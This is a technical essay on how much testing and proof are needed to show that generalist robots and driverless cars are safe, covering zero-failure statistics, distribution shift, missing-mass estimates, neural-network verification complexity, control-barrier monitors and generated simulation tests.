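The figures rise into the billions because a reliable comparison requires many deaths. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and cars that are 20 per cent safer about 43. Chance commonly moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so the safer cars would pass the test only about half the time. In 11 billion miles, the expected deaths are about 124 and 99, and the safer cars would pass four times out of five. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement, a quarter of the size, takes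 215 billion miles, because the necessary distance grows at least with the inverse square of the improvement.

These figures assume that the human death rate is a known constant, as Kalra and Paddock acknowledge, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) writes that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their cars in easy conditions with human averages that include difficult ones.

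In the same discussion, Derek Jones called the RAND calculation of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass operation, and 100,000 cars on the road is already mass operation. Jones is right that the number of years depends on an arbitrary fleet size, and fleets have driven far more since 2016. But the number of miles does not depend on fleet size, and somebody has to bear the risk of driving them.

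### Why the number of factors drops out

The number of failure-free trials needed, n ≈ 3/p, does not depend on how many environment factors there are or how many values each can take. The kitchen robot with ten factors and a factory arm with two both need 30,000 such trials to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Those trials could include at most 3 per cent of the kitchen's 1,048,576 combinations, and the limit would still be valid.

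A tester who draws a scenario at random from real use hits a harmful one with a probability equal to the residual risk, whether there are one or a million harmful scenarios. If the aim is to show that a single average risk is below a threshold, as He and colleagues recommend, the claim of exponential growth is wrong about the number of trials. That number does not grow with the variety of the world, although the variety may make it harder to build a robot that passes.

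The result assumes that the tester draws scenarios with the same frequencies as in use, that the trials are independent, and that the robot stays the same throughout. Representative scenarios are difficult to obtain in homes, since the families who volunteer to host a prototype may be tidier, richer or more patient than later customers. Keeping the robot the same is also difficult. As Koopman points out, every software update can invalidate earlier experience, and some companies may update weekly. If engineers repair a fault halfway through, under the strict rule they must start counting again.

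Finally, somebody must notice every failure. If observers miss half of them, 30,000 trials with no observed failures support a limit of only 1 in 5,000 on the failure rate. Delayed harm, such as a fire from a blanket left on a space heater, is especially easy to miss.

### One average or many guarantees

An average failure rate can hide a serious danger. Suppose a small child is in the kitchen in 1 per cent of uses, and the robot hurts the child in 1 of every 100 of those uses but otherwise never fails. Its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but all of the risk falls on homes with children, where no regulator would knowingly allow the robot. Koopman calls these concentrations of risk "hot-spots" and argues that they matter for public acceptance even when the overall statistics look good.

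The 30,000 trials cannot rule this out. Only about 300 of them would have a child present, and by the zero-failure rule, 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for kitchens with children, the tester would need 3 million trials if children were present only at their natural rate. Placing a child-sized dummy in the kitchen for every trial would reduce the number to 30,000.

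A maker may therefore want a separate guarantee for each *environment type*, meaning a group of similar environments. With m types, this takes m times 3/p trials. Drug-safety analysts do something similar when they apply the rule of three separately to age groups and to men and women. The table below shows how many trials the kitchen robot needs if the limit is 1 in 10,000 for every type.

| What the guarantee covers | Number of types | Failure-free trials | Time at one trial a minute |
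|---|---|---|---|
| All uses on average | 1 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Each kind of company (nobody, one adult, a small child, several people) | 4 | 120,000 | 12 weeks |
| Each pairing of company and counter grip | 16 | 480,000 | 11 months |
| Every combination of all ten factors | 1,048,576 | 31 billion | 60,000 years |

The maker needs more trials of each type to be 95 per cent confident that all the guarantees hold at once, because each additional guarantee is another chance to be wrong. With 16 types, each needs about 58,000 trials instead of 30,000.

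In the last row of the table, the work again grows exponentially. If s factors define the types and each has four values, there are 4^s types. The work need not grow with the total number of factors, which can be much larger than s. A parent has good reason to ask for a guarantee that covers small children, but probably nobody needs one for the combination of a patterned, floury, split-level counter, a steamed-up camera and a garbled instruction. Choosing s is therefore partly a decision about who deserves separate protection, which is not a statistical question.

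### When use differs from testing

*Distribution shift* is a difference between how often scenarios occur in testing and how often they occur in use. One way to measure it is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of scenarios. Write P for the distribution in testing, Q for the distribution in use, and TV(P, Q) for the distance between them. The scenarios in which the robot fails are one such set, so its probability cannot differ by more than that distance:

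failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + TV(P, Q).

With a tested limit of 1 in 10,000 and a shift of 1 per cent, the failure rate in use could be as high as 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 99, which is about a hundred times the tested limit. The rate would be this high if no test kitchen had a dog, 1 per cent of customers' uses involved one, and the robot failed every time it met one.

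The inequality gives the worst case, and many shifts do much less harm. If every scenario in use also occurred in testing, and none has become more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double. A city with twice as many rainy days is therefore a manageable problem for a car tested in rain. The danger comes mainly from conditions that testing omitted or barely covered. The statistical argument thus depends, as covering arrays do, on testers thinking of the relevant conditions in advance.

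A maker would also struggle to show that a shift is small enough. If the maker doesn't know where the failures are, a limit near 1 in 10,000 holds only if the distance is also on the order of 1 in 10,000. The maker would have to rule out new conditions that occur once in 10,000 uses, which takes about 30,000 observations of real use in the new place by the zero-failure rule. These observations don't require running the robot, but the maker would need about as many of them as a fresh test needs trials.

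### Trials in the same home

Fifty trials in one home share the same counter, lamps, floor and family. If the robot copes with the first few, it will probably cope with the rest, so the later trials add little information. Statisticians measure this resemblance by the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two trials in the same home, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. For b trials in each home, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average is about

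total trials / (1 + (b − 1)ρ).

Suppose a company runs 50 trials in each of 20 homes, and the correlation between trials in the same home is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration. Dividing the 1,000 trials by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 shows that they are equivalent to about 93 independent trials. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be roughly 3/93, or 3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for 1,000 independent trials.

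Doubling the trials in each of the 20 homes raises the equivalent number of independent trials only from 93 to 96, and no number of further trials in those homes can raise it above 100. Doubling the number of homes instead raises it to 185. At 50 trials per home, the company would need about 6,500 homes to match 30,000 independent trials.

A company can avoid estimating the correlation by treating each home as a single trial. It could place robots in randomly chosen homes for, say, a month. If none of them fails, the exact form of the rule requires 59 homes (ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), rounded up) to support a claim that fewer than 5 per cent of homes see a failure in a month, and 299 homes for fewer than 1 per cent. A trial in 59 homes is affordable, but the claim it supports is weak, because a company with 100,000 customers could meet it and still have failures in nearly 5,000 homes every month.

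Failures can also occur in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses how much testing is needed to regain confidence in a driverless car after failures, and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than their number alone would imply. A cluster suggests that the trials resemble one another, which makes the successes less informative too.

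### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 trials may be tolerable for dropped bowls, but not for deaths. If a million robots each did a thousand jobs a year, that limit would allow 100,000 failures a year. Reducing this to about one a year would require a failure rate of one in a billion, and showing that rate by the zero-failure rule would take 3 billion trials. Aviation engineers had the same problem decades before household robots went on sale.

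In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

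Butler and Finelli also examined whether a *reliability growth model* could reduce the testing needed. Such a model extrapolates from the rate at which a program improves as its programmers find and remove faults. They fitted one to an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after its programmers had removed one bug to 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. The model predicted that the program would be reliable enough once 23 bugs had been removed, but that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. Testing tends to reveal the most common faults first, so each successive fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

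Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief that changes with evidence. If an observer begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

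t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. Showing that it has an even chance of running a billion hours without failure takes a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that systems can be extremely reliable, as telephone exchanges in the United States had been for years. They argued that nobody can know beforehand, from testing alone, that a particular system will be. They also warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to predict it in one environment from tests in another.

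One response is to require less reliability from the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate, redundant safety mechanisms for any further reliability they needed. That limit is close to what 30,000 trials can show. They later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems, and that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is sound and each result is judged correctly.

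### Adding trials to confidence held beforehand

Before a driverless car goes on the road, its makers have reviewed the design, run simulations and perhaps verified a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Researchers at City, University of London, and Heriot-Watt University have developed a cautious way to count this evidence, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the method.

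Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify their choice of prior, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when the test produces no failures. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a partial statement, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the car meets its design goal". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

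In the main example, the design goal is a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, but the assessor only has to show that the car is no worse than they are. The most pessimistic prior puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is acceptable therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95 per cent sure, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1.

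Suppose testers are 90 per cent confident that a car meets its safety goal rather than merely matching the human death rate, and they want to be 95 per cent confident. Miles without a death raise their confidence because a car that meets the goal is more likely to achieve them. Such a car has a better than 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone, while a car at the human rate has a chance of about 47 per cent. The first chance is 2.1 times the second, which raises the odds that the car meets the goal from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or 95 per cent. The test therefore takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the zero-failure rule requires. If the prior confidence is only 10 per cent, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the test takes 476 million miles. For a kitchen robot with a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 trials and a design goal 100 times better, the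 same calculation gives about 7,500 trials with 90 per cent prior confidence and 52,000 with 10 per cent.

The reduction in testing is only as justified as the prior confidence it relies on. That confidence might come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, but generalist robots are too new to have much of one. Testing under this method also cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the prior gives no reason to believe the system is better than that. Failures during testing can also make the method require more testing than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

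They apply the same reasoning to a move from one city to another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, just enough to support the claim there. If its makers are certain that City B is no more dangerous for it, they need no further miles. If they are 99 per cent confident, they need about 19 million in City B, and if they are 80 per cent confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the 90 per cent confidence in the design goal does not carry over to City B, where the makers start with only the weaker belief that it is no worse than City A. The same figures apply to a software update that the makers believe has done no harm. Good evidence that two cities are alike can therefore save a company that wants to expand more than 100 million miles of driving.

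### The chance of meeting something new

A tester can also ask how likely the next scenario is to be of a kind that has never come up. Ecologists have the same problem when they want to know how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. The total probability of all unseen kinds is the *missing mass*, and the usual estimate of it, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is very simple:

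missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Suppose a company records 1,000 cooking sessions in randomly chosen homes and sorts them into kinds by the ten kitchen factors, and 40 kinds appear only once. A session picked at random from the 1,000 has exactly a 4 per cent chance of being of a kind that is missing from the other 999. The next session the company records is compared with 1,000 sessions instead of 999, so the chance that its kind is new is also about 4 per cent.

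Software testers have adopted the estimate for fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the code as a species and uses the chance of discovering a new one as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same limit for a campaign that has exposed no errors. The limit holds only if an error would show up as a new species. If a robot drops one bowl in a thousand under familiar conditions, the limit does not cover those drops unless testers count the drop itself as a new kind of event.

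A robot may also succeed in new conditions. If 4 per cent of sessions involve new conditions and the robot fails in 1 per cent of those, they add 4 failures in 10,000 sessions to its residual risk. To keep that contribution below 1 in 10,000, the robot would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 400 of the sessions with new conditions. Experiments are needed to determine how well robots with learned policies handle such conditions.

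The Good-Turing estimate, unlike the zero-failure rule, depends on how many factors the tester lists. Adding the household pet as an eleventh factor splits some familiar kinds into several, and more of them will have occurred only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They measure the share of use that falls into kinds with fewer than five examples. This share rose as they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 kinds by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, and it reached about 95 per cent with still finer divisions. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis.

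Pal and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. The 95 per cent figure probably reflects small samples and fine categories more than a general problem, since any data set will reach 100 per cent if the categories are fine enough to make every example unique. Their method is more useful for comparing data sets under one fixed description, or for finding which activities have too few examples.

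The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws from a distribution that does not change. It gives zero if no kind has occurred exactly once, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cautions against assuming that unseen kinds have no probability. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a new proof that no estimator achieves a small percentage error for every distribution, however large the sample. The Good-Turing estimate does achieve it for distributions with *heavy tails*, in which many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the total. The missing mass also stays high for these distributions.

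In a typical heavy-tailed case, the probability of the j-th most common kind of session is proportional to 1/j². The missing mass, which is the probability that the next session is of a kind not yet seen, then falls only as the inverse square root of the number of sessions. If it is 4 per cent after 1,000 sessions, a company would need about 160 million sessions to reduce it to 0.01 per cent. If there were instead just 200 equally common kinds of session, the missing mass would be below 0.01 per cent after 2,000 sessions.

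Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, expects open roads to have a heavy tail of rare events. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he notes that many of these events are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's pole looks much like a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign.

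The zero-failure rule still holds when hazards are heavy-tailed, but finding and fixing hazards becomes much less effective. Suppose a robot's residual risk of 1 in 10,000 consists of 100,000 separate hazards, each of which occurs once in a billion uses. A test of 30,000 trials will reveal about three of them. If engineers fix all three perfectly, 99,997 remain, and the residual risk is almost unchanged. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that under such conditions it may be economically infeasible to discover enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident of safety, even when all the evidence about the known ones is good.

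## Proving safety mathematically, and what the proof costs

Testing finds rare hazards slowly because each one has to occur before anyone can record it. A mathematical proof avoids this wait. It starts from a *model*, a set of equations or rules describing the robot and its surroundings, and shows that no scenario the model allows ends in harm. The proof does not depend on how often each scenario occurs. While 30,000 clean trials support the claim that the residual risk R is below 1 in 10,000, a proof establishes that f(x) = 0 for every scenario x in the model, so R = 0 within the model.

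The earlier calculation showed that one run at a 90-centimetre counter rules out contact at nearby heights. It was a small proof of this kind, but proofs about whole robots have to bound many quantities at once. He et al. call the goal *provable deterministic safety* and report progress mainly for systems in simple environments. To their knowledge, nobody can yet prove that a driverless car will never crash on real roads.

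### Reachability

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states from which harm can follow. A state is a list of numbers describing the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and which way it faces. The simplest version uses a grid:

1. Divide the range of each number into 100 points, so that every combination of points is one cell.
2. Mark the cells in which harm is already happening, such as those where the robot is touching a person.
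3. For each unmarked cell, consider every action open to the robot and the worst response from the person. If every action could lead to a marked cell within the next tenth of a second, mark this cell too.
4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass marks nothing new.

From any cell still unmarked, the robot has at least one action that keeps it among the unmarked cells, whatever the person does. A rigorous version also has to bound what happens between the grid points.

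A robot on a flat floor has a state with three dimensions, two for position and one for heading, so the grid has 100^3 cells, or one million. Adding a person, who also has a position and a heading, gives six dimensions and 100^6 cells, or one trillion. A computer that checks a billion cells per second takes a thousandth of a second for one pass over the first grid and about 17 minutes for the larger grid. With another person in the kitchen, one pass would take 32 years.

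This exponential growth comes from using a grid, and other methods avoid it. An engineer can enclose all the states the robot might be in with a box, which takes only 12 numbers to describe in six dimensions. At each time step, the analysis calculates how far the state could move along each dimension and enlarges the box to match. But the box also contains combinations that the robot could never reach, such as top speed at the end of a braking manoeuvre. These errors can build up until the box overlaps a person whom the real robot would have missed, and the proof fails although the robot is safe. He et al. call this problem conservativeness and list it with computing time as a reason why proofs have not scaled to complex robots. Where the analysis needs more precision, engineers can cut the box into smaller ones, but this can bring back the exponential growth. Halving every side produces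 64 boxes in six dimensions and 16,384 in the fourteen dimensions needed for the angles and speeds of a seven-jointed arm.

### Checking a neural network

In a learned robot, a neural network chooses the actions, so a safety proof has to cover the network too. *Neural-network verification* checks whether every input in a stated region P leads to an output in a region Q of allowed outputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives this as the usual form of the problem.

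Much of this research concerns networks built from *ReLUs*, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a gripper, in metres per second, from the distance x to the nearest hand, in metres:

speed = max(0, x − 0.2) − max(0, x − 0.7).

The proof must show that the speed never exceeds 0.5 for any distance x from 0 to 1 metre. Each of the two ReLUs is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. If both are inactive, the speed is 0. If only the first is active, x is at most 0.7, so the speed, x − 0.2, is at most 0.5. If both are active, the speed is exactly 0.5. The second cannot be active alone, because x would have to be both below 0.2 and above 0.7, so these three calculations cover all of the infinitely many distances in the range.

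A quicker method bounds each term separately. The first term is at most 0.8 and the second at least 0, so the speed is at most 0.8. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because when the first term reaches 0.8 the second is 0.3.

A network with n ReLUs can have 2^n cases, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that working through them one by one does not scale to large networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Their program extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes how the program temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input and repairs these inconsistencies as it goes. The textbook warns that the worst case is still exponential.

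Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex could analyse networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

Tools have improved greatly since then. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that held its sixth round in 2025, has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Robot foundation models, the large networks that direct many generalist robots, are even bigger. OpenVLA, released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the classifier. Many of these models also contain operations other than ReLUs, and the methods above do not handle those operations directly.

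The gap is larger than parameter counts suggest, because the difficulty also depends on the range of inputs the proof must cover. Some of the competition's questions about the large classifier concern changes to a single pixel of one photograph. A kitchen robot's maker would need a result for every image a camera might record in any kitchen.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding an input that breaks the rule is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. Running the network on such an input quickly confirms that it breaks the rule, but finding one is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

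The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

then equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and it uses only one ReLU. A network can add up these expressions for all the clauses, with a few extra ReLUs to exclude values between 0 and 1. Its output equals the number of clauses only if some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A program that could always tell whether a network can produce a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT as well. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* extends the hardness result to networks with a single layer of ReLUs and one output.

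These results concern the hardest networks, and the ones engineers build may be easier to verify. However, adding random noise to a ReLU network's parameters does not make exact verification easy, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026). The simplex algorithm, by contrast, is usually fast, and although it takes exponential time on some contrived problems, slight random changes to those problems remove the difficulty.

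Verification time also depends on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives algorithms that take about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps for a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and a description of length N. This is polynomial in N if d and ℓ stay fixed, but for an ACAS Xu network the exponent is 30. If only the brightness and contrast of one image vary, the possible inputs form a two-dimensional region, so the relevant d is 2 however many pixels the image has. Each further condition that a maker allows to vary independently can add a dimension, and the running time of these algorithms grows exponentially with d.

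### Whether the cost has to be exponential

The same paper shows that no algorithm can substantially improve the exponent if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is true. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this hypothesis in 1999. Under it, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε > 0. Researchers usually relied on it to argue that a problem requires exponential time.

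The hypothesis is false. In late October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their complexity blog, OpenAI announced a refutation, and Anthropic published another. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms solve 3-SAT in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent now grows a little more slowly than n. The improvement is slight, because squaring n raises √log n by only 41 per cent.

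For neural networks, the refutation removes a reason to believe that verification must take exponential time, but it doesn't provide a fast method. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to every problem whose solutions a computer can check in t steps, which includes finding an input that breaks a rule. The exponent then depends on t, which is at least the number of parameters the computer must read. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and dividing that number by √log t, which is roughly 4, leaves an exponent far above 300, the exponent for trying every case.

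A weaker hypothesis may also serve much of the old one's purpose. Brunner and colleagues return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves such logic problems in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms are consistent with it. The translation from 3-SAT to networks uses a number of ReLUs proportional to the number of variables and clauses, so Brunner and colleagues' framework applies to it. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method can verify every network with r ReLUs in 2^(r^(1−ε)) steps, which is not quite an exponential bound, though the difference would hardly matter to an engineer.

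The new algorithms are also useless in practice, and both refutation papers say that nobody is meant to run them. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best existing ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lower that point from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody outside the field would feel any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

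P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved in polynomial time, remains open. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a November 2026 proof about its algebraic counterpart did not settle it. The exact methods now used to verify ReLU networks take exponential time, and a polynomial-time method is therefore neither known nor ruled out.

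### Proving the parts separately

*Compositional verification* divides the robot into parts and proves each one under stated assumptions about the others. A kitchen robot might have one component that locates people, one that plans movements and one that drives the motors. The proof for the first component shows that its distances are correct to within 5 centimetres. The planner's proof relies on that accuracy and shows that the planner never requests a path closer than 30 centimetres to a person. The motor controller's proof relies on being given such a path and shows that the controller stays within 5 centimetres of it. Together, the three proofs show that the robot stays at least 20 centimetres from a person who stands still.

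At 100 grid cells per dimension, splitting a six-dimensional system into three two-dimensional parts can reduce the total from a trillion cells to 30,000, or 10,000 for each part. In that case, the number of cells grows with the number of parts instead of exponentially with the total number of dimensions. This only works if a short assumption can summarise everything about the other parts that affects the safety of the part being checked. If the planner's safety depends on the full state of the motors, its proof has to include the motors' dimensions too.

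In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, an agenda drawn from discussions at an AI conference, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) consider it computationally intractable to verify an embodied system end to end, and recommend verifying its parts separately. For the interfaces between parts, they propose structured descriptions such as scene graphs, which list the objects in view and the relations between them. They present most of this as future work. They also warn that failures often come from poor coordination between components, or from prioritizing one goal over another at the wrong moment. Separate proofs will miss such failures unless the guarantees cover coordination.

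Writing the guarantees is itself difficult. Zheng and colleagues observe that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels and neural activations have no meaning that a safety rule could refer to. A faster computer would not solve this, because a verification program needs an exact definition of the forbidden output before it can start.

### Proving a monitor instead of the model

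A *runtime monitor* is a simpler, separately checked component that watches the robot and overrides the learned model when the robot is about to break a limit. Because the monitor passes on only safe commands, engineers don't have to prove the model itself safe. The proof has to cover only the monitor, its sensors and the brakes.

A *control barrier function* is one way to decide which commands are safe. It is a formula h that is zero or positive in safe states, together with a rule that stops it from becoming negative. Suppose the kitchen robot rolls straight towards a person who is standing still, at speed v and distance s, and can brake at a metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the spare distance is

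h = s − v²/(2a).

At 1 metre per second with braking of 2, the stopping distance is 25 centimetres. If the model commands an acceleration u, the distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/a, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/a. The rule is that h may fall no faster than κh, where κ is a constant the engineer chooses. Rearranged, this gives a limit on the command:

u ≤ −a + aκh/v.

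The table shows the limit at 1 metre per second with κ set to 5 per second.

| Distance to the person | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration the monitor permits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 cm | 40 cm | 2 m/s² (speeding up) |
| 45 cm | 20 cm | 0 (holding speed) |
| 35 cm | 10 cm | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 25 cm | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. The robot can always obey the rule, because full braking shortens the stopping distance exactly as fast as it uses up the distance to the person. Together, these facts prove that the robot stops before it touches the person, for any starting distance and speed with h at or above zero and any command the model might issue.

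The proof for this one hazard involves two dimensions, distance and speed. It does not become harder if the learned model has 7 billion parameters, or if the maker widens the claimed range of tasks by adding new recipes, bowls and ways of phrasing an instruction.

The monitor restricts what the robot can do. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes half a second to stop, and in that time the person covers 75 centimetres and the robot another 25. The robot has to start braking when the person is a metre away, which would leave it almost unable to work in a small kitchen. A robot moving at a quarter of that speed needs only 20 centimetres.

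Stopping also has to be safe. It usually is for a robot on wheels, but a two-legged robot that cuts its motors falls over, and one that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil creates a new hazard. Zheng and colleagues list other fallbacks, including less autonomy, a smaller working area and a request for human help. Each fallback needs its own argument that it is safe when the monitor triggers it.

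### What the proofs assume

The stopping-distance proof is correct for a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If oil on the floor halves the braking, a robot that starts to brake at 1 metre per second, 25 centimetres from the person, will hit them at about 0.7 metres per second. The mathematics is still correct, but the model does not describe an oily floor. Engineers who anticipate oil can assume weaker braking and prove the result again, but the robot will then have to move more slowly.

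Assumptions about perception matter more. The formula takes the distance s as given, but s may come from a learned model working from camera images. If that model fails to detect a child behind a cupboard door, the monitor calculates a large spare distance and permits full speed. The two-dimensional proof leaves out lighting, steam, clutter and the camera's view, all of which affect whether s is correct.

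Suppose a proof shows that the robot cannot hurt anyone by collision as long as its assumptions hold. Then

collision risk ≤ probability that an assumption fails.

Even with the proof, a company needs about 30,000 representative uses without a broken assumption to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 under the zero-failure rule. But the proof makes this evidence easier to gather. Failing to detect a child counts as a broken assumption even if the robot was nowhere near the child, so testers can find such errors in camera recordings without putting anyone at risk. The results for one set of kitchens also apply to every task the robot does there, as long as the task doesn't change what the camera sees.

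He and colleagues object that barrier functions and reachable sets require explicit assumptions about the environment. They would rather represent its uncertainty as a probability distribution and prove a limit on the residual risk. For manipulation robots, they cite a threshold of 1 failure in 10,000 items. Such a limit is easier to prove, but the distribution is itself an assumption, and distribution shift can invalidate it. An advantage of explicit assumptions is that a robot can sometimes check them while working, for instance by measuring how quickly it slows down each time it brakes. Zheng and colleagues want future systems to monitor their assumptions this way, because sensor faults, unfamiliar surroundings and changes in human behaviour can invalidate a guarantee after deployment.

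Even a monitor whose assumptions always hold protects only against the hazards in its formula. Manufacturers already certify limits on distance and force as protective functions on industrial robots, but such limits would not stop a robot from heating a metal bowl in a microwave. To prevent that, the monitor would have to recognise metal and predict what a microwave does to it. It would probably need its own large learned model, which engineers could not verify either.

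## Experiments with generalist robots under varied conditions

Engineers can prove that a monitor works without knowing what the learned model will do, but a monitor covers only a few hazards. To find out how well the model itself performs as conditions change, they have to run it. Most recent experiments test a *policy*, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually train a policy on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person guiding the robot, or a hand-held copy of its gripper, through a task.

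These experiments address two questions that counting and statistics do not answer. The first is whether the failures of a robot with a learned policy depend on a few conditions or on many at once. The second is whether a robot that works in the homes where its makers tested it will also work in other homes.

### Generated tests in a simulated kitchen

Li and colleagues generated tests for GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's controller for humanoid robots, in a simulated kitchen with eight objects. Their program builds each task by applying a sequence of grammar rules. "Put the bread on the table" takes three rules, one for the action and one for each object. The *depth* is the largest number of rules the program may apply in one task, so a greater depth allows longer tasks.

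The program then works backwards from the last step of each task to find the starting conditions the task requires. A robot can open the microwave and then close it if the door starts closed and the microwave is not running. It can never open the microwave twice in a row, because the first step leaves the door open and the second needs it closed. The program discards impossible tasks and pairs each remaining task with the starting conditions that make it possible, and each pair is called a *configuration*.

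| Depth | Well-formed tasks | Possible tasks | Configurations | Tests to cover every pair | Tests to cover every triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 63 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
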